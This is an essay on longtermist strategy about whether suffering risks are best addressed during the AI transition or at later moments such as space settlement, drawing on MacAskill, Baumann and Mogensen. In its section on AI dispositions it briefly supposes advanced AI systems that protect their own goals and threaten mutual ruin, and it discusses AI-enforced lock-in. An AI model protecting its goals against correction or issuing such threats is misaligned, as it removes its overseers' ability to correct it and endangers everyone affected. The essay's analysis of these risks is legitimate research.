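# Whether moments after the AI transition could be more pivotal for suffering risks

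## What makes a moment pivotal for suffering risks?

A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of vastly more suffering than has occurred on Earth so far. Many people who work to reduce s-risks focus on the arrival of advanced AI because they expect it to determine how the long-run future goes. They may be right, but much might also remain undecided afterwards. The decisive events might come later, when a civilization from Earth spreads into space, meets another civilization, or faces conflict between very powerful AI systems. If so, some of the money and effort now going into AI might prevent more suffering if people saved it for later.

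The definition follows Sotala and Gloor's *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017). They take such quantities of suffering seriously because future populations could be very large. They cite estimates that a single star could support 10^25 minds and that humanity could eventually colonize tens of millions of galaxies. If even a small fraction of those minds lived in hellish conditions, their total suffering would far exceed all the suffering in Earth's history.

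The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* defines the term differently, counting an event as an s-risk if the suffering is significant relative to all the future suffering that we expect and could do something about. Under this definition, the worse we expect the future to be, the bigger a catastrophe has to be to qualify. A fixed threshold is easier to use when comparing one period with another. Baumann's (2018) *A typology of s-risks* sets a demanding one, requiring an s-risk to exceed current suffering by several orders of magnitude. It therefore does not count factory farming as an s-risk, even though meat production kills about 70 billion land animals a year.

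Baumann sorts s-risks by how the suffering comes about. Incidental s-risks are side effects. For example, a future civilization might run enormous numbers of detailed simulations for scientific research, some of them containing minds that suffer. Agential s-risks involve intent. In an escalating war, one side might threaten to create suffering on a vast scale to make the other yield, and then carry out the threat. Natural s-risks need no powerful agent. An example would be animals on a great many planets suffering from hunger, disease and predation, as wild animals do on Earth. (If human settlers put the animals there, the s-risk is incidental.) Baumann worries least about natural s-risks, since nobody has found any sign of life elsewhere. The Center on Long-Term Risk is a little less dismissive, and points out that the absence of visible alien intelligence does not show that other planets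 lack sentient animals.

Different kinds of suffering risk can be acted on at different times. Moral advocacy today might affect how a later civilization treats simulated minds, but nobody can relieve suffering on a distant planet before reaching it.

### The AI transition and what might follow it

The AI transition is the period in which AI systems match and then exceed humans at most work and decision-making. It could be short and eventful. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse expect about a century's worth of technological progress in a decade once AI meaningfully substitutes for human researchers. Even events after the transition could therefore happen within the lifetimes of people now living, including some that would otherwise be centuries away.

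Three later moments are worth comparing with the AI transition. One is the settlement of space, in which actors from Earth take control of the resources of the Solar System and then of other stars. *3 stages of competition for the long term future* treats Earth, the Solar System and the galaxy as successive arenas in which a single actor could take control of civilization's long-run course. Another is an encounter with an alien civilization, which would introduce power and values that nobody on Earth had shaped. The last is bargaining or conflict among mature AI systems, meaning AI systems far more capable than humans that control large resources after the transition. These moments could overlap. For example, two AI systems might well fight over which parts of space each gets to settle.

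### Pivotal moments and leverage

A moment is pivotal if much of the uncertainty about how much suffering the future holds resolves during it. This alone doesn't give anyone a reason to act. Sotala and Gloor hold that a risk merits work only if its outcome would be severe enough, it has some reasonable probability, and the work could reduce its severity or probability. A pivotal moment can meet the first two conditions even if a small group of altruists can do nothing about it.

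The philosopher William MacAskill supplies the missing concept. In assessing the "hinge of history" claim, that our own time is the most influential there will ever be, MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, defined the influence of a time as the expected good that one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, as opposed to investing it. Put "suffering prevented" in place of "good" and the result is what we can call leverage. Let S be the total amount of future suffering and E its expected value, the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Then the leverage of time t is

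L(t) = E[S, with no extra spending] − E[S, with one extra unit spent directly at t].

To illustrate the gap between pivotality and leverage, MacAskill describes a hunter-gatherer who has a chance to shape the entire future of the human race but no way of knowing it. The hunter-gatherer has no leverage, even though the time is extraordinarily pivotal.

An individual may have little influence in an important period because of ignorance or crowding. In an earlier essay, *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, MacAskill remarked that the 20th century might have been more important than the 17th, but that an altruist might have had more direct impact in the 17th because only a fifth as many people were alive.

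Suppose, as a toy example, that two moments, A and B, can each turn out badly or less badly. The two outcomes differ by 1,000 units of suffering at A and by 100 at B. At both moments, the chance of the less bad outcome equals its supporters' share of the contested resources, which starts at half. Governments and giant companies compete to influence A, but hardly anyone tries to influence B.

| | Moment A | Moment B |
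|---|---|---|
| Suffering at stake | 1,000 | 100 |
| Resources in the contest | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Gain in probability from one extra unit | about 0.0000005 | about 0.0005 |
| Leverage, L(t) | about 0.0005 | about 0.05 |

The extra unit moves the supporters' share from 500,000 in 1,000,000 to 500,001 in 1,000,001 at A, and from 500 in 1,000 to 501 in 1,001 at B. A is ten times as pivotal as B but offers a hundredth of the leverage. In general, with evenly matched sides, L(t) is roughly the suffering at stake divided by twice the resources in the contest, so higher stakes increase leverage only if they attract a proportionally smaller increase in resources.

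Baumann (2020), in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, notes that a vast number of individuals will shape a long or large future, and that this dilution of each individual's influence arguably cancels the astronomical stakes exactly, unless one is in an exceptional position. He adds that people alive today might be in such a position because, if the future is large, nearly everyone who will ever live comes after us, and we can affect them but they cannot affect us.

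The toy example assumes that everyone with resources is fighting over the same thing, but often they won't be. Most powerful actors may not care how much suffering a given policy involves. A small group that asks them for a concession they can easily make might then meet very little resistance, however powerful they are. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests something similar about political systems that favour compromise, where even a minority that cares about powerless beings could prevent a large share of incidental and natural s-risks. Opposition on the particular question is what dilutes a group's leverage, and it is harder to estimate than raw power.

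L(t) also depends on knowledge. MacAskill imagines a unit of resources that yields one unit of value if its holder makes the right decision and nothing otherwise. If we have a 60% chance of deciding correctly and some later person has an 80% chance, that person's leverage is a third higher with the same options. The options may also change. If our best option is worth 1, and a later person has an even chance of finding one worth 2 or one worth 0.5, the expected value of waiting is 1.25 and we should pass the resources on. If the chance of the good option is only 10%, the expected value falls to 0.65 and we should spend them ourselves. Leverage also varies between people living at the same time. A poor farmer with no access to the relevant opportunities has little leverage even at the most pivotal moment in history, so MacAskill would, strictly speaking, prefer the term "person-times".

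In *The Hinge of History Hypothesis*, Mogensen (2022) discusses two points that the definition leaves unclear. One is whose beliefs count. MacAskill says that the probabilities in "expected good" are ours, yet he treats past people's ignorance as reducing their influence. Mogensen proposes asking what a person would choose, given their own beliefs, if they were trying to do the most good, and then using our probabilities to value that choice. L(t) makes sense on that reading.

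The other unresolved question is where to draw the line between spending and investing. MacAskill counts time spent recruiting more altruists as investment, but seems to treat a lasting change in a society's values as direct spending. A better distinction is between work that produces resources for somebody to spend again (money, recruits, skills) and work that changes the outcome without further spending. If anything done for a distant payoff counted as investment, nearly all work on s-risks would be investment, and L(t) would be too close to zero at every time to be useful. Even with the better distinction, moral advocacy falls partly into both categories.

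### Steady states

L(t) counts suffering over the whole future, so it depends heavily on whether a change made at t lasts. Baumann addresses this question in *How can we influence the long-term future?*, where he describes history as a continual shift in the relative power of different value systems, a shift that may at some point stop. He calls the stopping point a steady state.

A steady state could take several forms. A single dominant actor, or singleton, might hold all the power and shape the universe by its own values, which could be a negotiated compromise, as under a world government. Or several stable centres of power might persist. If they cooperate fully on a compromise, the result is equivalent to a singleton with compromise values; otherwise, conflict between them remains possible. The last form is extinction, after which nobody from Earth would shape the universe. Baumann gives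 priority to reducing suffering, and an empty universe would contain none, but he says that trying to make extinction more likely would be clearly wrong because it would be extremely hostile to other people's values and would breed conflict. He prefers to improve the steady states in which somebody survives.

Lasting influence depends on reaching a steady state because later upheavals can otherwise undo it. Suppose advocates persuade the leading powers of some century to protect digital minds, and each later century has a 10% chance of an upheaval that wipes out the effect of their work. If a steady state arrives after three centuries, the protection has a 73% chance of surviving until then and being fixed in place, perhaps for billions of years. If it arrives after fifty centuries, the chance is about 0.5%. If it never arrives, the chance that the protection survives keeps falling towards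 zero. Knowing what is coming would not help much either. Baumann gives the example of an altruist in 1700 who knows that the industrial revolution is coming but would still struggle to change its outcome.

Baumann grants that someone could in principle shift history's course permanently without a steady state, but thinks this would be very hard to do predictably. The Center on Long-Term Risk uses the weaker notion of a persistent state, which the world does not leave for a very long time once it has entered it. This weaker notion is probably enough for the argument. It also helps to treat lock-in as a matter of degree, though Baumann uses the word as a synonym for a steady state. An event can greatly reduce the number of likely long-run outcomes and still leave some important ones open. For instance, one government might secure permanent control of Earth without having settled its policy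 on aliens.

Baumann guessed that a steady state was less than 50% likely within 1,000 years, assuming no extinction. He doubted that advanced AI was close, and that part of his reasoning has aged badly. He did allow for a sudden acceleration, in which thousands of years of history at the present pace would fit into a short span and people alive at the start would have more influence over how it ended. A commenter on the essay doubted this, arguing that if events outpace humans, the most likely explanation is that humans have lost most of their power. The objection seems good, and it applies more strongly to plans to act after the AI transition than to plans to act before it.

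The case that later moments matter most requires the long-term future to remain unsettled through the AI transition and then become at least partly fixed at or after the moment in question. If a steady state arrives during the transition, later events such as space settlement will only carry out what has already been determined. And if no steady state ever arrives, the effects of what people achieve at a later moment will eventually fade, just as those of the AI transition would.

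### What a defender of later moments must show

A later moment can be pivotal only if the outcome is still open when it arrives. A war between AI systems could cause most of the suffering in the future without being pivotal, if choices made during the AI transition had already made the war and its conduct almost certain.

Someone must also be able to influence the outcome at that point, which means L(t) must be high. This requirement concerns particular people with modest resources, who need to understand what is going on and have some way to affect what far more powerful actors do.

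Resources must also be able to reach those people. MacAskill accepts that great opportunities in a million years' time are irrelevant to us if we are certain that we cannot pass anything on that far, but he adds that it is hard to be certain of this, and that even a small chance of success could be very valuable. Besides money, the resources might include research or a well-placed institution, provided that it survives the AI transition in the hands of people who still want to prevent suffering.

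## Why might the decisive moments come later?

MacAskill thinks it quite unlikely that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. His two arguments, one from probability and one from history, are not specifically about suffering, and Mogensen rejects both. Baumann has separate reasons for thinking that the worst s-risks lie further ahead, although he also makes one of the better arguments against waiting for them.

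### The base-rate argument

The argument from probability starts with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the self-sampling assumption, which is that before looking at any evidence, you should reason as if you were a random member of the population you belong to. Your chance of being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is then 100 in 5.4 million. MacAskill applies this rule to influence. If civilization settled just 0.1% of the stars in the Milky Way, each with as many people as Earth will have, there would be a trillion trillion future people. Your chance of being among the million most influential would be one in a million trillion, about the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. With only a hundred trillion people to come, the chance is still one in a hundred million.

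A low prior isn't fatal by itself. Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has a prior probability of about 1 in 10^68, yet we believe our eyes when someone deals the cards out. But if they come out in perfect order, we suspect that nobody shuffled them. MacAskill thinks the hinge of history claim deserves the same suspicion. When people reason their way to the conclusion that they live at the most important time ever, they have more likely made a mistake than discovered the truth. Current events are always easier to see than those of the distant future. MacAskill's example is Li Si, a philosopher of the Qin dynasty, who urged his ruler to conquer the rival Chinese states because this was "the one moment in ten thousand ages". (Li Si had a point, since the conquest succeeded and China had emperors for most of the next two thousand years.)

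Raising a prior of 1 in 100 million to a probability of 1 in 10 requires evidence that is about 10 million times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. A randomized trial that just reaches statistical significance provides a factor of about 3. MacAskill doubts that informal arguments about AI or extinction deserve much more weight than that.

Mogensen objects that MacAskill assesses a different claim from the one people usually make. In MacAskill's version, we are among the most influential people in a future that does turn out to be astronomically large. People who call our time the hinge of history usually mean that the future might be cut short, so they are unsure how large it will be. Let N be the size of the population in millions. If we knew N, our chance of being among the million most influential people would be 1/N. Since we don't, our chance is the average of 1/N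 over the possible futures, E(1/N), which can be far larger than 1/E(N). Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. Then E(1/N) is at least 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, which is thirteen orders of magnitude above one in a million trillion.

This is a good reply for people who worry about extinction, but it does little for those who worry about s-risks. Mogensen gets the higher figure from futures in which hardly anyone comes after us, and those futures contain hardly any suffering to prevent. If the suffering at stake is proportional to N and we weight each possible future by that amount, the chance that we are among the million most influential people becomes E(N × 1/N) / E(N), or 1/E(N). This is the tiny figure that Mogensen showed was wrong for the unweighted question. For s-risks, then, MacAskill was right to ask about our place in a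 future that is actually large.

The base-rate argument has a different weakness, which MacAskill partly accepts. It compares today with the next billion years, but someone deciding whether to spend now or save should compare today with the times that saved resources could reach, perhaps the next thousand years. If we treat those ten centuries as equally likely to be the most influential, ours starts at 10%. Evidence that is nine times as likely if ours is the most influential century as if it isn't would raise that to 50%, and informal arguments about AI could well be that strong.

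MacAskill also grants that our time is unusual. Civilization is still small, so a given sum of money is a large share of the world's resources. Everyone lives on one planet and can communicate almost instantly, whereas a message to the nearest star would take four years. Growth is also too fast to last. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years every atom in the galaxy would have to support 10^19 times today's economic output. He regards rapid growth as the strongest argument that we live at an especially influential time, because fast-changing societies are more likely to develop the technologies that determine how the future goes.

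Toby Ord, a philosopher who has written on existential risk, proposed a prior on which earlier people are more likely to be influential. MacAskill prefers to treat our early position as evidence, partly because Ord's prior would imply that the most influential people very probably lived in the past.

Most of these peculiarities will still exist in a century or two. Light crosses the diameter of the asteroid belt in about an hour, so even a civilization spread across the Solar System could have something like a shared conversation. The peculiarities are therefore reasons to expect more leverage in the whole period before interstellar settlement than after it, and the AI transition is only one part of that period. The base-rate argument leaves a modest presumption that some later century offers more leverage than ours, but it doesn't help identify which one.

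### The inductive argument

MacAskill's other argument is that the people we could pass resources to will probably be more influential than we are. He uses "influence" to mean the good people can expect to do by spending directly. He argues that it has grown over time, mainly because people's knowledge and opportunities have grown, and that both will probably keep growing.

MacAskill asks us to imagine a well-educated European in 1600 with money to give away. This person believes witches can summon storms and piles of straw generate mice. They have no idea how long the future might be, and they regard slavery and the torture of heretics as proper. We would much rather they left the money to us. He thinks we would also prefer that a donor in 1970 had left their money to us, though that comparison is closer. Researchers had not yet developed the idea of a nuclear winter, and little work on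 the risks of AI was possible. Philosophers had barely begun to study population ethics, which bears on how much future people matter.

MacAskill argues that even if later people always know more, some generation should spend its resources instead of saving them, because learning will eventually slow down and each generation that waits has less of the future left to influence.

Ignorance is a serious problem in work on s-risks. Jesse Clifton stepped down as executive director of the Center on Long-Term Risk in January 2025. In *Leadership change at the Center on Long-Term Risk*, he wrote that he had become increasingly convinced that we are clueless about whether interventions aimed at s-risks reduce expected suffering or increase it. The other researchers on the organization's conceptual team had come to a similar view, while the rest of the staff and the board had not. If Clifton is right,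 present leverage is close to zero, and a later generation that could at least tell which interventions reduce expected suffering would have a great advantage. But his worry also applies to saving money for later, since someone would eventually have to decide how to spend it, so waiting helps only if more knowledge would solve the problem.

Mogensen makes several objections to the inductive argument. One is that it rests on less historical evidence than it seems to. MacAskill compares the present with 1600, 1920 and 1970, but says little about whether people in 1600 were more influential than people before them. He mostly shows that we are more influential than anyone before us, and his own base-rate argument should make him suspicious of that conclusion. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the prior chance of being among the million most influential of them is at most 1 in 100,000.

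Mogensen also finds it surprising that influence would rise over time, since earlier people affect later ones and never the reverse. MacAskill's claim that it has risen depends on counting much of what earlier people did for later generations as investment, which he excludes from his measure of influence.

The most important objection for the choice between saving and spending is that a rise in the value of direct spending doesn't by itself favour saving. Suppose a unit of resources did 1 unit of good in 1600 and does 100 today, whether it is spent directly or invested. Direct spending has become a hundred times better, but at no point would anyone have gained by investing instead. If we extrapolate from this record, we should expect direct spending and investing to do equal good in the future too.

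Mogensen's logic is correct, but his scenario requires saving to be unusually risky. If a sum of money does a hundred times as much good now as in 1600, then saving it until now would have been better than spending it then, even without interest, unless it had at most a 1% chance of reaching us and going to the right purpose. A 1% chance may be about right for 1600, and people who want to save through the AI transition also have to worry that their money will be lost or misused.

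The inductive argument is evidence that later people will know more about s-risks than we do, but it is weaker evidence that they will be able to act on that knowledge. Humans did not hand most of their decisions to something more capable than themselves in any of MacAskill's historical cases, so the trend is little guide to how much power altruists will have after the AI transition.

### What is different about suffering

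An s-risk can begin at any time while a civilization exists, so a civilization that comes through the AI transition intact remains exposed. Because extinction is permanent, someone who wants a flourishing future cannot leave this year's extinction risk to a later generation. This reason for putting the earliest danger first does not apply to someone who wants to prevent suffering. Preventing an s-risk that would start 10,000 years from now and last a billion years would avert almost as much suffering as preventing a similar one that would start tomorrow.

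Settling space also affects extinction risk and suffering risks differently. MacAskill thinks it would make extinction only slightly less likely. One asteroid could no longer kill everyone, but the annual chance of a large impact is about one in a hundred million, and a hostile superintelligence could cross space too. Baumann (2019), in *Risk factors for s-risks*, treats settlement as a danger because a civilization with advanced technology could multiply the number of sentient beings as it expanded, making much more suffering possible.

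Continued exposure to risk doesn't by itself make any later moment pivotal. Suppose the chance of an s-risk is 2% during the AI transition and 0.1% in every century afterwards. The combined risk from the later centuries matches that of the transition after about 2,000 years and reaches 9.5% after 10,000 years. Yet if the s-risks would be equally bad, each later century is at most a twentieth as pivotal as the transition. To show that a later moment matters more, one has to explain why the risk would be concentrated there, as it might be if a few decisions about space settlement affected thousands of star systems.

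In 2020 Baumann gave reasons for thinking that such points lie well ahead. Baumann (2020), in *Thoughts on patient philanthropy*, discusses whether altruists should save money for future problems, and suggests that saving may appeal especially to people focused on suffering. Serious s-risks require technological maturity, which he thought was arguably far away. He also held that people can generally do more about a risk in the years just before it materializes than long in advance, and that there were few urgent ways of reducing s-risks directly. (His points about investment returns and risk aversion concern whether saving works, not when the risks will come.)

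The largest s-risks do seem to require mature technology, since nobody can run astronomical numbers of suffering simulations without enough computers and energy. But the decision that leads to them may come long before that technology exists. The designers of an AI system might determine in one decade how its successors treat simulated minds for the next million years.

The claim that work close to a risk is more effective has a similar difficulty. MacAskill's example of AI supports the claim, since altruists in 1970 could have done little about AI when nobody knew what form it would take. People working close to an event know who has the power to decide and what they are deciding. But governments and companies know this too, and by then they may have spent years defending their positions. Early work is therefore best where a small group can set a default that others later take for granted.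 If the details matter, or if nobody yet knows which institution will be in charge, it makes more sense to wait.

In a public Q&A in September 2020, Baumann said that s-risks might turn out to be too unlikely, or too far in the future, for anyone to do something about them yet, but he believed neither at the time. At the end of 2025, the Center on Long-Term Risk described its research as mainly about reducing conflict and promoting cooperation in interactions involving powerful AI systems, which would be hard to justify if all the opportunities to reduce s-risks lay centuries away.

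### Dilution and the population bottleneck

Baumann (2019), in *Thoughts on longtermism*, sets out the argument that a larger future dilutes each person's influence, and compares this to lobbying. Federal policy affects more people than a single state's policy, but each lobbyist has a smaller share of the influence over it. If N people share influence equally over what happens to all N of them, each has 1/N of the influence over N lives, or one life's worth, however large N is.

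If the two effects cancel in this way, the size of the future is no reason to focus on it, and the difficulty of predicting it is a reason to work on the present instead. The cancellation isn't exact. When a measure fails by 100 votes, 51 people switching sides would have reversed the result, whether a million people voted or a billion. Baumann mentions voting as an exception but sets it aside, which seems reasonable because results this close become rarer as the electorate grows.

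His main reply is that people alive before space settlement have more than an equal share of influence, because nearly everyone else comes after them. He calls this a population bottleneck. Suppose the 8 billion people alive today jointly determine some fraction of how things go for a trillion trillion successors. Each person's influence, measured in lives, is then that fraction times 10^24, divided by 8 billion.

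| Fraction of the outcome that people alive today determine | Influence per person, in lives |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1.25 trillion |
| One in a million | 125 million |
| One in a trillion | 125 |
| 8 in a million billion | 1 |

People today drop to an equal share only in the last row. Even a very slight lasting influence would give them far more.

MacAskill concludes that our ability to affect the future but not the past makes little difference, since the first person ever to live has only twice as many lives ahead as the median person. He is right about the number of successors. The advantage in the table comes from the small number of people who share the position, which MacAskill counts separately when he grants that our civilization is tiny compared with what it may become.

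Lasting influence is hard to achieve. If each century undoes 10% of what remains of today's influence, even people who began with complete control would each have only one life's worth left after about 31,000 years. According to *Thoughts on longtermism*, the argument therefore depends on a steady state, though Baumann thinks even the possibility of one gives present people significant influence in expectation.

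The bottleneck applies to anyone who lives before large-scale settlement, so it isn't an argument for acting during the AI transition in particular. Suppose settlement begins in 2150, when 10 billion people are alive. They have the same trillion trillion successors as we do, and if they jointly determine the same fraction of the outcome as we do, each has four fifths of the influence of a person today. Their fraction might well be higher, because others would have less time to undo what they did. Baumann himself was fairly agnostic about whether people in this century are more influential than those in the last one or the next.

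The bottleneck does count against moments after settlement is well under way. If a civilization met aliens after a million years of expansion, its altruists would compete for influence with an enormous number of other agents, and a fund set up in the 21st century would probably be a negligible share of total wealth. Saving money to spend just before settlement begins avoids this problem.

AI could end the bottleneck sooner. Baumann had in mind a population that grows by spreading through space, but it could also grow if developers copy AI systems. If those copies act as independent agents with their own goals and resources, agents on Earth could outnumber today's humans many times over before anyone leaves for another star. The last people in a privileged position would then be those who live through the AI transition. If the copies instead carry out the wishes of a few owners, the number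 of independent agents would hardly change, although power may be much more concentrated.

### Are serious s-risks still far away?

Baumann made his judgement about timing in 2020. Progress in 2025 and 2026 has given more reason to doubt that mature technology is far away than to doubt that the largest s-risks need it. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), an interview recorded in July, Ord argues for keeping a broad range of dates in mind but thinks transformative AI is likely a decade away. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions*, puts the chance of AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045.

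Technological maturity is a separate milestone from the AI transition, but it may follow soon after. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a century of progress per decade. If that pace began in 2034 and lasted, and the technology for the worst s-risks was three centuries away at the old pace, that technology would arrive in about 2064. Factories, energy supplies and spacecraft might take longer to build than to design, so it could arrive a good deal later, but it is no longer safe to assume that it is centuries away.

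The Center for Reducing Suffering (CRS), which Baumann co-founded with Magnus Vinding, has shifted its attention in the same direction. Its *Strategic plan* is inspired by patient philanthropy in a broad sense. CRS aims to put future suffering reducers in a better position through research, community-building and stable institutions. It is agnostic about how best to influence transformative AI because it is uncertain whether, when and in what form powerful systems will emerge. Its plans for 2026, set out in *CRS Fundraiser 2025* (2025), fit that approach. They list a fellowship, a book, events and more research on s-risks, but no separate programme on AI.

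AI became much more prominent during 2026. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Should Suffering-Reducers Focus on AI?* presents both the case that AI could be a hinge-of-history technology and the sceptical view that it is one important cause among many. *The case for suffering-focused AI governance* calls for substantial research on the subject. By December the Center was trying to raise $100,000 to hire one or two researchers in AI or space governance, and it planned to start a working group on s-risks and AI governance in January 2027.

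The Center for Reducing Suffering still works on the later moments. Its *Essay contest* is about space expansion and future suffering, and an accompanying set of research questions lists both AI and space as areas likely to be especially important in its near-term work. The group has only about three full-time staff, so its choices are weak evidence about where leverage is highest, but they do show that people who began with a patient outlook now see reasons to work on AI without waiting.

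Baumann's own principle, that people can do most about a risk in the years just before it materializes, also favours working now on s-risks that arise directly from the AI transition, since those years may already have begun. For risks that depend on space settlement, the principle still favours saving some resources, but perhaps for decades rather than centuries.

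## Will the AI transition settle the outcome first?

Saving resources for space settlement, or for any other later moment, makes sense only if something important is still undecided by then. The AI transition might leave nothing important undecided, because whoever controls the first very powerful AI systems, or the systems themselves, may be able to determine the course of civilization for as long as it lasts.

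### How an AI-enforced constitution could last

*AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, gives the most useful definition of lock-in. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches humans across most intellectual work.) The paper applies the term to particular features of the world, such as who governs it or what values powerful actors hold. A feature locks in at a given time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before then and only a much smaller set of outcomes has a non-trivial probability afterwards. A locked-in feature can still change. For example, a society could be locked into a cycle of boom and slump that repeats forever.

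MacAskill adopts this definition in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. He argues against the view that, extinction aside, the effects of what we do now will eventually fade. History so far supports that view, but he compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably until it settles in a slot. Rulers have lost control of the future because they died, they could not choose their successors' values, and inventions, rebellions and foreign rivals upset their plans. AI could remove most of these obstacles to lasting control.

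Suppose that a country, a company or a world government dominates everyone else after AGI arrives, and wants its constitution to last. MacAskill, following Finnveden and colleagues, describes how it could proceed:

1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives that AGI the means of enforcement. The AGI might run the state itself. Or military and police robots might obey the constitution, refer unclear cases to the AGI and stop anyone from building robots that don't.
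3. It stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how the system behaves, in many places, so that no single accident can destroy them all.
4. As the working AGIs learn and change, it reloads the original from time to time to check that they still have the same goals.

MacAskill compares the last step to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton whenever the Supreme Court interprets the US Constitution. This step separates the scheme from every earlier attempt at a permanent constitution because it would stop small errors of interpretation from building up over generations.

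The first step is the weak point. Nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the goals they intend, and the later steps would preserve any mistake. The original AGI would also have to decide questions that the drafters never considered. If the constitution forbids cruelty to "persons", and someone asks 500 years later whether simulated minds are persons, the answer will depend on how the developers happened to train the system, even though this is one of the largest questions about future suffering.

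The scheme doesn't require a single dominant power. A country could use it within its own borders, and the effects would be permanent if the country kept a stable share of world power. Two countries could also program their military and police AIs to enforce a treaty, though each would need to inspect the other's systems and understand their weights far better than anyone can today. Such a treaty could permanently ban the torture of digital minds, or guarantee each side the right to do whatever it likes to the digital minds in its own territory.

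### Rulers who never leave

Other technologies could have similar effects. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, the regime could have lasted indefinitely.

Rulers who accept death could design their successors instead. Most new minds will probably be AI systems, whose makers can choose their preferences, so a future dictatorship might not need surveillance or terror, because its subjects would sincerely approve of it. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances as older scientists die and people with better views replace them. If moral progress works the same way, even a free society may end that progress by designing its descendants to share its present morality. For example, if it does this before people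 care about simulated minds, its descendants might never care about them.

People may also be able to modify themselves. MacAskill's examples are a religious zealot who makes their faith immune to evidence and a political extremist who proves their loyalty by making their support for a party irrevocable. He thinks other people might face social pressure to make themselves unshakeably abhor views their community rejects. Such changes matter for the long term if the people who make them hold power for a very long time.

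Of all these mechanisms, concentrated power is the most directly connected to suffering. MacAskill thinks that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic, and so more likely to do things like torture their enemies for entertainment. A dictator also has little reason to compromise, so a minority that cares about powerless beings would lose its best chance of winning concessions that require little sacrifice from others. And as technology nears maturity, fewer inventions remain that could upset the regime.

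A government doesn't need any of these technologies at the start. If it can secure its position for 10 years, it may use that time to secure another 20, and then use those 20 to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". But longer terms are not enough. If each term is twice as long as the last and the government has a 10% chance of losing power in every term, it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten terms, or about 10,000 years, and a 6% chance of lasting a billion years. If the chance of losing power instead starts at 10% and halves with each term, the government has an 81% chance of lasting forever. The theory therefore works only if the yearly risk of losing power falls faster than terms lengthen, which is plausible if rulers spend each term improving an AI-based system of enforcement.

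MacAskill thinks people can probably already begin such a process. He suggests that even the American Founders may have done so, if the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds its AI-enforced institutions on liberal ideas. That is one possible success out of a great many attempts to found something permanent, so it is weak evidence about how often such attempts succeed.

### The character of the first powerful systems

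The mechanisms so far could preserve almost any values, but another argument for acting during the AI transition is specific to s-risks. Preventing a particular s-risk in the distant future would normally require forecasting a world that AI has changed beyond recognition, in far more detail than any forecaster has managed. Agents make part of that world predictable, because an agent with a goal keeps pursuing it in circumstances that nobody foresaw and usually tries to protect its ability to do so. People who influence what the first powerful AI systems value, and how those systems make decisions, can therefore affect many possible futures without predicting any of them in detail.

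Some dispositions look dangerous in nearly all of those futures. Spite and sadism evolved in humans, and training might produce something like them in an AI. An AI with little to lose could also be dangerous. If it cared only about making paperclips, it would regard an empty universe and a human utopia as about equally worthless, so it could threaten mutual ruin without risking much. Designers might also avoid goals that a small error, such as a reversed sign in a formula that rewards happiness, could turn into a wish to cause suffering.

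This is a good reason to expect some leverage during the transition, even without complete lock-in, but it assumes that the dispositions last. AI companies now replace their leading models every few months. The character of any one model may matter little unless its successors inherit it, either because the companies keep using the same training methods or because the model helps to design its successors. The argument applies best to the first systems able to protect their own goals, and altruists may not recognise them in advance.

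Changing dispositions in the right direction is also difficult. Progress in alignment, the work of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, might produce an AI that almost shares human values instead of one with no interest in minds. The AI that almost shares human values could cause more suffering if it fills the universe with sentient beings and gets something important about them wrong. The effect of general alignment work on s-risks is therefore unclear, and working directly on traits such as spite makes more sense. Even that may have to wait until researchers know what the first powerful systems will be like. If so, altruists should hold some resources back for a few years, but not until the settlement of space.

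### How much will this century decide?

MacAskill himself does not expect this century to settle most of what matters. He estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century. Let V be the value of the future, and let H be everything that happens up to 2100. The variance of V then splits into two parts:

Var(V) = Var(E[V | H]) + E[Var(V | H)].

The first part is the uncertainty that events up to 2100 resolve, which MacAskill estimates is about a third of the total. The second part, which he estimates is about two thirds, is the uncertainty that remains on average afterwards. If we instead measure uncertainty by the standard deviation, which is in the same units as V, it falls by only about 18% by 2100.

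An average reduction of a third could mean that this century will narrow the range of outcomes moderately whatever happens. It could also mean that there is a one-in-three chance that this century settles everything, and that it otherwise settles nothing. Someone saving for later moments could accept the second possibility, since they would waste their savings a third of the time but otherwise find the whole future still open.

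Not all of the other two thirds belongs to later moments that somebody could influence. Part of our uncertainty about the future concerns facts that are already fixed, such as whether aliens live in nearby galaxies. Learning these facts would reduce the variance without giving anyone more influence over the outcome. Some of the rest may be resolved by a long series of small accidents, with no pivotal moment.

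The AI transition also doesn't account for the whole third. MacAskill includes the widespread settlement of space among the events that could have lasting effects this century, along with AI-enforced institutions, concentrated power and the first immortal beings. He attributes most of the reduction in uncertainty to things other than human extinction and AI takeover. If settlement begins before 2100, the uncertainty it resolves counts towards the same third. The share that AI resolves before anyone leaves for another star must be less than a third, and how much less depends on how much settlement contributes.

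His estimate also concerns value, which includes happiness, freedom and achievement as well as suffering. Suppose the future will contain either 0 or 1,000 units of good and, independently, either 0 or 200 units of suffering, with both amounts equally likely in each case. If value is the good minus the suffering, the good contributes 250,000 to the variance in value and the suffering contributes 10,000. An event that settled only the good would then remove 96% of the variance in value but none of the variance in suffering.

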